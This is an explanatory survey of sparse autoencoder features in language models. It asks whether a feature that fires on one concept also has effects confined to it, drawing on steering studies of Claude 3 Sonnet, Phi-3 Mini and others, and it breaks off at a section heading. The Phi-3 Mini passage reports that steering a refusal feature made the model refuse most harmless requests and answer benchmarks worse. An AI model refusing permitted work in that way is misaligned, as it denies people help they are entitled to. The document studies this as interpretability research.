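# Whether dictionary features that fire on one concept also have effects confined to that concept

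## What a dictionary feature is and the two senses in which it can be about one thing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from a dictionary of thousands or millions. These components are called dictionary features, and many are easy to recognise. One fires on text in Arabic script, another on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on bugs in computer code. A feature that stands for a single concept is called monosemantic. Neural networks' own units are seldom monosemantic, so SAEs became a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer these networks into parts people can understand.

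People read dictionary features to find out what a model is representing as it processes a text, and turn them up or down to change what the model writes. Reading requires that a feature fire only when its concept is present, while control requires that adjusting the feature change only outputs related to the concept. A feature can meet the first requirement but not the second. For example, when an experimenter turns up a feature that fires on one topic, answers on unrelated topics can change too. Researchers disagree about what these off-target effects mean. The feature may be less specific to the concept than its firing suggests, its effect may spread through overlap with other features, many parts of the model may respond to it, or its description may be wrong.

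### Activations, logits and neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, for each token, a long vector of numbers that successive layers update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection, performs a computation, and adds the result back to the stream. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, while MLP layers apply simple nonlinear units, called neurons, at a single position. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and each output stays in the stream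 unless a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Because the stream is a sum, multiplying the output weights of an early component by the input weights of a later one gives the strength of the direct connection between them, however many layers apart they are. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. A vector added to the stream at layer 12 is therefore available to every later component. Its downstream readers are the components that respond to its direction, which can be heads, neurons, later features or output tokens.

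A single neuron is usually a poor unit for understanding a neural network, because it can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The vision model Inception v1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this when each feature is rarely active. This causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

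A neuron can also come to respond to several concepts without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common, mutually exclusive situations A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Ordinary language-model training can thus favour neurons that cover several concepts, which is a reason to look for concepts outside single neurons.

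### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

The standard recipe appears in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Let $h$ be the activation vector at some point in the model. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's encoder vector, $b_i$ is a bias, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature stays silent until $h$ points far enough along $w_i$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

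$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a decoder direction, the vector that feature $i$ contributes whenever it fires. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big]$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, the SAE could avoid almost all of the activity penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate. With the factor, one can treat each $d_i$ as having length one and multiply the activation by its original length.

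Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that the features don't account for.

SAEs have many variants. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) lists some that replace ReLU with a version that has a jump (JumpReLU) and others that keep only the $k$ most active features (TopK). In all of them, the encoder detects and the decoder generates, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) puts it. The two use separate weights, so the encoder vector $w_i$ determines when a feature fires and the decoder vector $d_i$ determines what it then adds to the stream.

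The SAE is trained on activation vectors, and no term in its loss depends on the model's outputs. The loss is therefore the same whether a direction $d_i$ changes one logit or ten thousand. Bricken and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage, because effects on the output can then serve as an independent check on the features. But it also means that the method does not guarantee that a feature's effects will be confined to one concept. Where they are, that is an empirical finding about the model.

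Some later SAEs do include the model's outputs in training. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, objected that the standard loss may use capacity on features that matter little to the model's performance. They run the reconstruction through the rest of the model and penalise the difference between the resulting output probabilities and the original ones (the KL divergence). *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) pursues the same goal by following ordinary training with a short phase that uses both the output penalty and the reconstruction penalty. Neither method constrains the effects of single features, because the output penalty scores the whole reconstruction, with all active features present at once. Two features with effects outside their concepts would not be penalised if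 those effects cancelled each other.

### Steering, ablation and the first-order rule

Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, does this at the last token of each text, with $\alpha = 1$. Templeton and colleagues use a related method, clamping, in which they fix the feature's activation at a chosen value $c$ on every token and leave the rest of the model's activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Clamping amounts to steering with $\alpha = c - f(h)$, so the size and even the sign of the change can differ from token to token. Duan prefers the fixed addition because a clamp at 5, for example, raises a feature that is at 0 but lowers one that is at 8.

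Ablation goes the other way: the experimenter removes an active feature's contribution, $f(h)\,d$, and sees what changes. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, are careful about the comparison. They run the rest of the model, written $\phi$, on the SAE's reconstruction with feature $j$ and again without it, and take the difference in logits:

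$$\Delta_j = \phi\big(\hat{h} - f_j(h)\,d_j\big) - \phi\big(\hat{h}\big)$$

Comparing the ablated reconstruction with the original activation $h$ would have combined the effect of removing the feature with the SAE's reconstruction error.

Ablation has an effect only where the feature is already active, so it measures what the feature contributes there. Steering can add the feature's direction to text where the feature is inactive, and in that case it measures what the direction would do if it were present.

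For small changes a single rule predicts both. Let $u$ be any quantity later in the model, such as a logit or the activation of a later feature. Its gradient $\nabla u(h)$ records how fast $u$ rises as each coordinate of $h$ increases, and to first order

$$u(h + \alpha d) - u(h) \approx \alpha\, \nabla u(h) \cdot d$$

The inner product on the right is the overlap between what the reader responds to and what the feature writes. Suppose a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge has an overlap of 0.9 with one downstream reader, the logit of "bridge", and 0.2 with another, the logit of an unrelated word. At $\alpha = 4$ the first logit rises by $4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$ and the second by $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. This multiplies the odds of "bridge" by about 37 and the odds of the unrelated word by about 2.2, relative to any token whose logit has not changed. The second effect is smaller but still large enough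 to show up in samples.

Lowering the strength $\alpha$ does not separate the two changes, because both shrink in proportion and their ratio stays at 4.5. However, the number of outputs that count as affected does depend on $\alpha$. With a cut-off of 1.0, only "bridge" counts at $\alpha = 4$, while at $\alpha = 8$ the changes are 7.2 and 1.6, so both count. A count of the outputs a feature disturbs therefore means little without the strength and cut-off used to produce it.

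The rule is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the model. In the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues, the logits are nearly linear in the feature activations, so they could multiply out the weights to get each feature's effect on every token directly. In a deeper model, the gradient varies with $h$, and the same direction can overlap strongly with a reader in one sentence and hardly at all in another. Templeton and colleagues checked the approximation on two prompts to Sonnet. They estimated each active feature's importance as its activation times the overlap of its direction with the gradient, then ablated the features one at a time to measure their true effects. The estimates correlated with the true effects at about 0.81.

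Activation strength alone correlated with the true effects at only 0.12. One of the two prompts asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most affected the answer "Sacramento" included one for California, which ranked 97th by activation across the prompt, and one for the Los Angeles Lakers, which ranked 70th. Two prompts are little evidence, and the paper describes this one as somewhat cherry-picked. Still, the gap between 0.81 and 0.12 is large, and it suggests that how strongly a feature fires is a poor guide to its effects.

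### Activation purity and effect purity

A feature has activation purity if it fires only when one concept is present. It has effect purity if changing it changes only outputs that belong to one concept. "Monosemantic" can mean either, and people who use the word do not always specify which.

Activation purity is the degree to which a feature fires only on one concept. The best-documented case is the Arabic-script feature of Bricken and colleagues. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation exceeds 5. The feature misses some occurrences of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature fires instead, but purity does not require a feature to fire on every instance of its concept.

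The same feature's effects matched what it fires on. The output tokens it promotes most are Arabic characters and the fragments that encode them. Ablating it on a short Arabic passage worsened predictions of the Arabic tokens and improved the prediction of a full stop. Bricken and colleagues had made this match a criterion for a good dictionary. They held that one should be able to interpret when a feature fires, interpret its downstream effects, and find the two interpretations consistent. They rightly list these as separate criteria, because the first does not imply the others. Whether a feature fires only on one concept depends on its encoder and the texts the model is run on, but its effects also depend on its decoder direction and on every downstream component that uses that direction. Under the first-order rule, the effects are confined to the concept only if that direction has close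 to zero overlap with every output outside it, and ordinary SAE training does not take those overlaps into account.

Effect purity is also harder to define, because people conflate three properties of an effect: how many outputs change, whether those outputs are related in meaning, and whether the same outputs change in every context.

The number of outputs a feature affects is the easiest to measure. Duan calls it collateral spread. He takes a fixed panel of features from a later layer, counts how many shift by more than a threshold (0.05 in his main measure), and averages the count over contexts. He then divides by the size of the change in the logits, so that a feature does not score badly merely for being strong.

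A feature can change many outputs and still have a pure effect. In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of Sonnet online for 24 hours with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the announcement of the demonstration, most replies began to mention the bridge whether or not it was relevant. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The feature changed a very large number of outputs, on topics unrelated to San Francisco, but it moved them towards one concept. These effects are off-target if judged by the topic of the question, but not by the definition above, because the new content is all about the bridge. A feature that raised only the logits for "bridge" and "soup" would change far less, but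 its effect would be less pure.

Stability is how similar a feature's effects are across contexts. Duan takes the change in logits that steering causes in each context, averages these changes, and computes the cosine between each change and the average. The score is the mean of these cosines, and it is 1 when the feature always pushes the logits in the same direction. A second version of the score ignores the sign. If a feature's only effect is to raise one token's logit by 3 in two contexts and lower it by 3 in a third, the signed score is one third, but the unsigned score is 1 because the effect stays on the same line when it reverses direction.

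Low stability is as ambiguous as a high count. Hoang and colleagues separate features that carry fixed information, such as one for Paris, from features that support an operation, such as copying whatever word followed an earlier phrase. A copying feature should raise a different token in each text. If it raised a different token in each of a hundred contexts, all equally, its stability would be only 0.1, even though it would be doing the same job each time. High stability is ambiguous too, since the "bridge" and "soup" feature could raise exactly those two words in every context and score a perfect 1.

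Effect purity is defined by whether the outputs a feature changes belong together in meaning. No formula measures this, so a person or a model has to judge whether the changed outputs belong to one concept. Counts and cosines are easier to compute and are relevant to that judgment, but neither is sufficient on its own.

### Two tests of the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues set out to establish two claims about each feature they examined closely. The first, specificity, is that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. The second, influence on behaviour, is that intervening on the feature produces relevant downstream behaviour.

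"Scaling Monosemanticity" tests specificity by using another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about a thousand activating texts per feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weak ones included references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and various monuments. The feature also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text, and it was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The paper gives several possible reasons why weak activations are less specific, including interference between features and a slightly wrong description of the feature. It argues that this matters little because the largest activations have the most influence on behaviour.

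To test the second claim, the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed activation, and the model started to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This result is persuasive because they had interpreted the feature only from texts on which it fires, then intervened on texts where it did not, so their interpretation predicted behaviour they had not used to form it. Other features passed similar tests. Turning up a feature that fires on errors in code made the model report an error in a correct program, and pushing it below zero made the model ignore a real bug.

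Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature and the other examples because they were straightforward to interpret, and they warn that these examples do not represent the whole dictionary. Their second claim, about "relevant downstream behaviour", requires the right outputs to appear but does not require unrelated outputs to stay the same. A feature that made the model talk about bridges and also made it worse at arithmetic would satisfy it. Effect purity is therefore a stricter condition than the one these experiments tested. Templeton and colleagues did list, among the possible shortcomings of their method, cases in which a feature's effects diverge from what its activation pattern would suggest, but they said they had seen no evidence of this.

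## Features that fired on one topic and changed answers on others

In October 2024, five months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* reported off-target effects of a kind that Templeton and colleagues had seen no evidence of. Esin Durmus, Alex Tamkin and colleagues used standard sets of questions instead of individual demonstrations, so they could compare a feature's effect on its own topic with its effect on others. In November, researchers at Microsoft and the non-profit group EleutherAI published a related result on refusals in a much smaller model. Both models are old by now, but later work on off-target effects still starts from these two studies.

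### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Durmus and colleagues took 29 features from the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Most had descriptions related to social bias or politics, such as "gender bias awareness" or "pro-life, anti-abortion". An automated method wrote the descriptions by summarising the texts on which each feature fires. The researchers steered with one feature at a time, at nine strengths ("steering factors") from -20 to 20, a range they call arbitrary.

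The researchers gave the steered model four sets of multiple-choice questions. Two measured capabilities, with MMLU covering general knowledge in 57 subjects and PubMedQA covering biomedical research. The other two measured bias. BBQ covers nine kinds of social bias, including age, gender identity and disability, and the last set contains opinion questions about abortion and immigration. For each question, they sampled 10 answers and counted how often the model picked each option.

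Steering any of the 29 features by a factor between -5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU accuracy. Outside that range accuracy fell sharply, and the pattern on PubMedQA was much the same. Durmus and colleagues (2024), in the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, give an example with the gender bias awareness feature. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model offered versions with "he" and "she". At a factor of 5 it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12 it no longer mentioned the nurse and produced rambling text about women in elementary teaching. The bias results all come from factors between -5 and 5, so a general breakdown of the model does not easily explain them.

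Many features did what their descriptions suggest. Moving the anti-abortion feature from -5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47. But some features also changed answers on other topics:

- The gender bias awareness feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%.
- The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the feature for immigration itself raised it by only 3.9.

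According to the researchers, the anti-abortion feature does not appear to fire on texts about immigration, and the gender feature does not necessarily fire on texts about age bias. They give no firing rates for either.

### How closely the affected topics are related

Whether these effects count as off-target depends on how broadly one defines the concept. In American politics, people who oppose abortion also tend to oppose immigration, and a model trained on American text has probably learned the association. If the feature represents social conservatism, the 21.6-point effect is on target and "anti-abortion" is too narrow a description. Gender bias and age bias are more loosely related, as two kinds of prejudice that people often discuss together. That could explain some spillover, but it gives no reason to expect a larger effect on age than on gender.

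Two other results are harder to explain this way. One is the immigration feature's weak effect on its own subject. Its full description is about immigrants or foreigners taking jobs from native workers, a claim that some people make and others rebut. If the feature fires on both sides of that argument, it might not push the answers in either direction. The change of 3.9 points may also be mostly noise, since there were only 10 samples per question.

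A political neutrality feature raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points, more than the anti-abortion feature did. It also raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. The researchers interpret 50% as neutrality on abortion, but a model choosing at random between two options would also score 50%.

Prompting the model on one topic also changed its answers on the other, which helps to show where the spillover comes from. In the appendix, the researchers replace steering with five prompts on each topic that tell the model what to think, from strongly in favour to strongly opposed. Across the abortion prompts, the share of anti-abortion answers varied between 12.8% and 83.0%, and the share of anti-immigration answers between 16.3% and 51.45%. The spread on immigration was half the spread on abortion (35 points against 70). When the researchers steered with the anti-abortion feature, the ratio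 of the immigration spread to the abortion spread was 0.43 (21.6 points against 50). Across the immigration prompts, the share of anti-abortion answers varied between 29.6% and 51.85%.

By this measure, an instruction in plain English spilled over about as much as the feature did. So some of the spillover probably reflects how the model links the two topics, and would occur with any method of changing its views on abortion. But the comparison is fragile, because the extreme values all come from the two prompts that "generally" support or oppose abortion rights. Between the two "strongly" worded prompts, the shift was 55 points on abortion and less than 8 on immigration. The researchers call these experiments limited, and did not repeat them for gender and age.

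Wide effects can also be useful. Turning up either the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. These reductions spanned many topics but fit a single concept. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on BBQ, while turning up the neutrality feature lowered it slightly.

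Durmus and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Multiple-choice questions capture little of how a model behaves in conversation. Their method also steers the model while it processes the user's question, which may change how it interprets the question. They studied 29 features out of millions, chosen for their connection with bias, so they cannot tell from their results how common off-target effects are across the dictionary.

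### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) reported a feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, that affected both refusal of dangerous requests and school arithmetic. This is a clearer case than abortion and immigration because refusal and arithmetic have no obvious connection.

Researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after a language model's sixth layer, then asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. It refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped these features to 12 and tested them on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests that includes attempts to trick a model into complying. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect on refusals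 of harmful prompts.

They then compared two clamp values with the unsteered model and with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
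| Successful attacks over several turns (Crescendo) | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| Resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The rise in refusals of harmless prompts makes the model much less useful, but it does not count against effect purity because the effect is still refusal. The same is true of the bridge feature's constant mentions of the bridge.

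The lower benchmark scores count against the idea that the feature's effects are confined to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the lower scores came from wrong answers. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and the steered model picked option C far more often than any other. Its 36% score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The SAE's reconstruction error does not explain the loss, because the researchers added that error back in. General caution does not explain it either, since the system prompt also increased refusals but left the benchmark scores almost unchanged.

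To find out whether refusal is a special case, the researchers also steered with feature 216, which makes the model bring up Western philosophy. Like the refusal feature, it was among the features active during the Molotov cocktail refusal. Steering with it could lower benchmark scores even more than steering with the refusal feature did, and in one answer the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

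The damage varied by feature. Clamping a second refusal feature, 20528, to 12 left GSM8K at 76.9%, but MMLU fell to 57.5% and refusals of harmful prompts reached only 79.1%. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%.

The effects also depended heavily on steering strength. With both of Phi-3 Mini's refusal features clamped to 4, MMLU fell only to 65.8% and GSM8K rose slightly, while the success rate of one type of automated attack dropped from 53.8% to 13.0%. Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 more than tripled the loss on MMLU, from 10 points to 33. This does not contradict the first-order rule, because accuracy need not change in proportion to the logits, but such a large jump makes it unclear whether steering this strong is a fair test of the feature.

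The study is weaker evidence on whether firing predicts effects, because the researchers chose feature 22373 partly for its effects when turned up, and their evidence of what it fires on comes mainly from one refusal. They caution that a feature can control a behaviour without being monosemantic.

### Later tests of single features

Outside researchers cannot repeat the Claude experiment because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. Later studies used open models and had mixed results.

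He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, followed O'Brien's method to find refusal features in two small Qwen3 models from Alibaba. They tested the features on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In the larger model, steering raised refusals of harmful prompts from 68.5% to 95.0% and refusals of harmless ones from 3.2% to 51.6%. This reproduces the over-refusal, but they did not test the steered models on unrelated benchmarks. Steering with a random feature instead cut refusals of harmful prompts to 2.3%, but they counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so incoherent text would have counted as compliance.

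An earlier study had more encouraging results on side effects. Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, looked for features of Llama-3 8B that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Two of them showed the familiar trade-off between safety and usefulness. Turning up feature 9000 raised a safety score by 8.8% and lowered a general usefulness score by 16.3%, while suppressing feature 43692 raised safety by about 10% and lowered usefulness by about 26%. Suppressing feature 35831 improved safety by up to 18.9% and usefulness by up to 11.1%, but these peaks came at different strengths, so it is unclear whether any single setting achieves both.

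*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) is the follow-up closest to the original question. The paper studies a feature of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, that fires most strongly where the model disclaims having human thoughts or feelings. When the feature was turned down to one negative setting, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, but the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text stayed about as varied as before, so the model had not broken down. Each setting was tested on only 36 answers to three prompts. In a Qwen3 model, a similar switch came mostly with repetitive text, and a screen of 50 of that model's features found no further coherent example.

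The political features in *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) had a more contained effect. The 30 tweets on which one Llama 3.1 8B feature fired most strongly were all Republican, and Tam describes the feature as anti-Biden rhetoric. Adding it to the base model, the version before training as an assistant, made a passage on federal diversity programmes dismissive but left advice on cooking a steak unchanged. The effect went beyond Biden but stayed within partisan politics, much as the anti-abortion feature's effect extended to immigration. The same addition left the assistant version's answer on diversity programmes balanced, so the effect of a feature also depends on the model. Tam used 12 prompts and judged the texts by reading them.

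### What the activating texts did not predict

Durmus and colleagues concluded that a feature's effects need not match the contexts in which it fires, and Hoang and colleagues cite the study for this point. The anti-abortion feature changed immigration answers more than five times as much as the immigration feature did, which a reader would not have guessed from the texts on which the two features fire. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov likewise found that the inputs on which a feature fires are a poor guide to whether it will steer well.

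The cause is unknown because neither 2024 team measured what happens between the feature and the answer. The 21.6-point effect could arise because the feature also fires on immigration texts, because its direction overlaps with that of an immigration feature, because later components respond to political opinion in general, or because the feature's description is wrong. Telling these explanations apart would require data on how often the feature fires on immigration texts, how far its direction overlaps with others, and which later components respond to it.

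O'Brien and colleagues say their observations do not explain the mechanism, though they suggest that the drop in benchmark scores points to "a lack of modularity" in the features. A feature with a single, well-defined meaning could cause the same drop if many other parts of the model relied on it.

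## The view that scattered effects mean the feature is not about one thing

The most direct explanation of off-target effects is that the features causing them are not monosemantic. On this view, a feature that changes both refusals and arithmetic is a mixture of concepts, even if it fires only on dangerous requests. The argument starts from the purpose of finding features, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe as splitting activations into units that play faithful, understandable roles in a model's computation. Knowing when a unit fires is not enough to establish its role, which also includes the unit's effects.

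### From function to meaning

The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers offer a dictionary feature as a unit of the model's computation, and not merely as a detector for outside observers to read.
2. What a unit of computation stands for depends partly on what it does, meaning what changes when it changes.
3. If changing a feature changes outputs unrelated to its supposed concept, the feature does not stand for one thing.
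4. Changing some features that fire on a single concept does change unrelated outputs.

If all four are true, those features are not monosemantic.

Some uses of features do not depend on their being units of computation. A company that wants to flag conversations about weapons needs a feature that fires on them, and can ignore the effects of amplifying it. But most people who study features hope to explain the model's behaviour, and a feature that only detects a concept is not enough for that. For example, a layer might carry a trace of a text's language that no later component responds to. An observer could use a feature for that trace to learn something about the text, but not to explain why the model answered as it did.

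The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet and Phi-3 Mini support the claim that some features have off-target effects. The other three views instead reject premise 3, the step from scattered effects to mixed meaning. If superposition spreads the effect, the feature can represent one concept even though its direction overlaps with those of other features. If many later parts of the model use the feature, it can have many effects while still representing one concept. If the label is wrong, the feature may represent one concept that people have misnamed, in which case the seemingly unrelated outputs are related to it.

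Premise 3 also needs a threshold. Nearly every direction in a model's activations overlaps slightly with nearly every output, so changing any feature moves almost all logits a little. Taken literally, the premise would make monosemantic features impossible. Its defenders have to specify how large and how unrelated the changes must be to count, and researchers' tests define these limits differently.

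### Encoded and used information

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, separated two tests of the claim that a unit represents a concept. The observational test checks whether the unit fires on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. The interventional test checks whether changing the unit changes the model's behaviour in the way one would expect if the unit represented the concept. They applied both tests to neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, for which GPT-4 had written about 300,000 explanations.

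The observational test used 300 neurons sampled from the small group with the best-scoring explanations. On average, these neurons fired on 64% of the test strings that their explanations covered. Only 50% of the strings on which they fired fit the explanation, so even their activation purity was poor.

The interventional test, called an interchange intervention, replaces a neuron's value with the value it takes on another input. Suppose a neuron is thought to represent years. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but give the neuron the value it takes on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. Unlike steering, this test inserts a value that the neuron takes on a real input.

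On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour as predicted on any task. Groups of neurons did better when the researchers chose them by measured firing. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So firing did predict effects, at least for hundreds of neurons at once, and much of the failure came from the written explanations. The study gives good reason to test both what a unit fires on and what it does, but it is weaker evidence that the two differ.

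A unit can also pass this interventional test while having off-target effects. A neuron that controlled both the year and the currency in a sentence about prices would pass, because intervening on it would still produce "2001".

### Changing a city's country but not its continent

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added the condition that changing one attribute must leave the others intact. Its benchmark consists of entities with several attributes each, such as 3,552 cities with a country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude. The researchers pick a set of features that supposedly carries one attribute, such as the country. They then run the model on a prompt about Paris, but set those features to their values for Tokyo. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.

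Let $E$ be the original city, $E'$ the city that supplies the new values, and $A$ the target attribute out of a set $\mathcal{A}$. The cause score is the share of swaps that transfer the target attribute:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\text{answer about } A = A_{E'}\big]$$

The isolation score is the share of answers about other attributes that stay as they were:

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[\text{answer about } B = B_{E}\big]$$

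The disentanglement score is the average of the cause score and the isolation score. An intervention that changed nothing would score 0% on cause and 100% on isolation, for an average of 50%. Scores near 50% are therefore poor, and the average may not show which half of the test a method failed.

The SAE that Huang and colleagues trained for Llama 2 7B scored 48.6% on unseen entities. The best supervised method, a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS), scored 60.1%. DAS uses examples of the desired behaviour to find a subspace of the activations where replacing the values changes the target attribute. The variant is also trained to keep the other attributes fixed.

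Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran a narrower test on four public SAEs. They used 40 cities whose country and continent the model predicted correctly, and trained a mask to choose which features to swap. Neurons served as the baseline and DAS as the ceiling. The figures below are percentages for swapping the country in layer 1. The two end-to-end SAEs came from Braun, Taylor and colleagues.

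| Units swapped | Country changed | Continent kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 |
| End-to-end SAE | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| End-to-end SAE with later-layer loss | 86 | 33 | 59 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 |

Some of the low scores reflect poor reconstruction. Passing activations through the Bloom SAE without swapping anything preserved only 56% of the model's knowledge of the cities. The OpenAI SAE preserved 95%, so reconstruction error cannot explain why information about the continent was kept only about half the time. The OpenAI SAE's features did little better than neurons, and the neuron mask swapped 89% of all neurons, which is close to copying the entire activation.

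This is evidence that sets of features have scattered effects, but a set can fail even if each feature in it stands for one thing. A dictionary might have one feature per city, for example. Its Tokyo feature would fire only on Tokyo, yet replacing the Paris feature with it would change the country, continent and language together. The dictionary would get a low isolation score even though each feature is about one city. Makelov and colleagues raise the general worry that concepts people find meaningful may not match the model's internal computations.

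Newer SAEs do better on RAVEL. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven designs, and the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, scored best. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average RAVEL score of 0.71 and a cause score of 0.68 for a widely used SAE on Gemma-2-2B. These imply an isolation score of about 0.74, so roughly a quarter of the answers that should have stayed the same changed. It is unclear how much a good score proves, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs with frozen random parts scored as well as fully trained ones. On a separate benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) again found that SAE features were no better than neurons for locating the variables a model uses, and that DAS was the best method.

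### How many outputs an ablation moves

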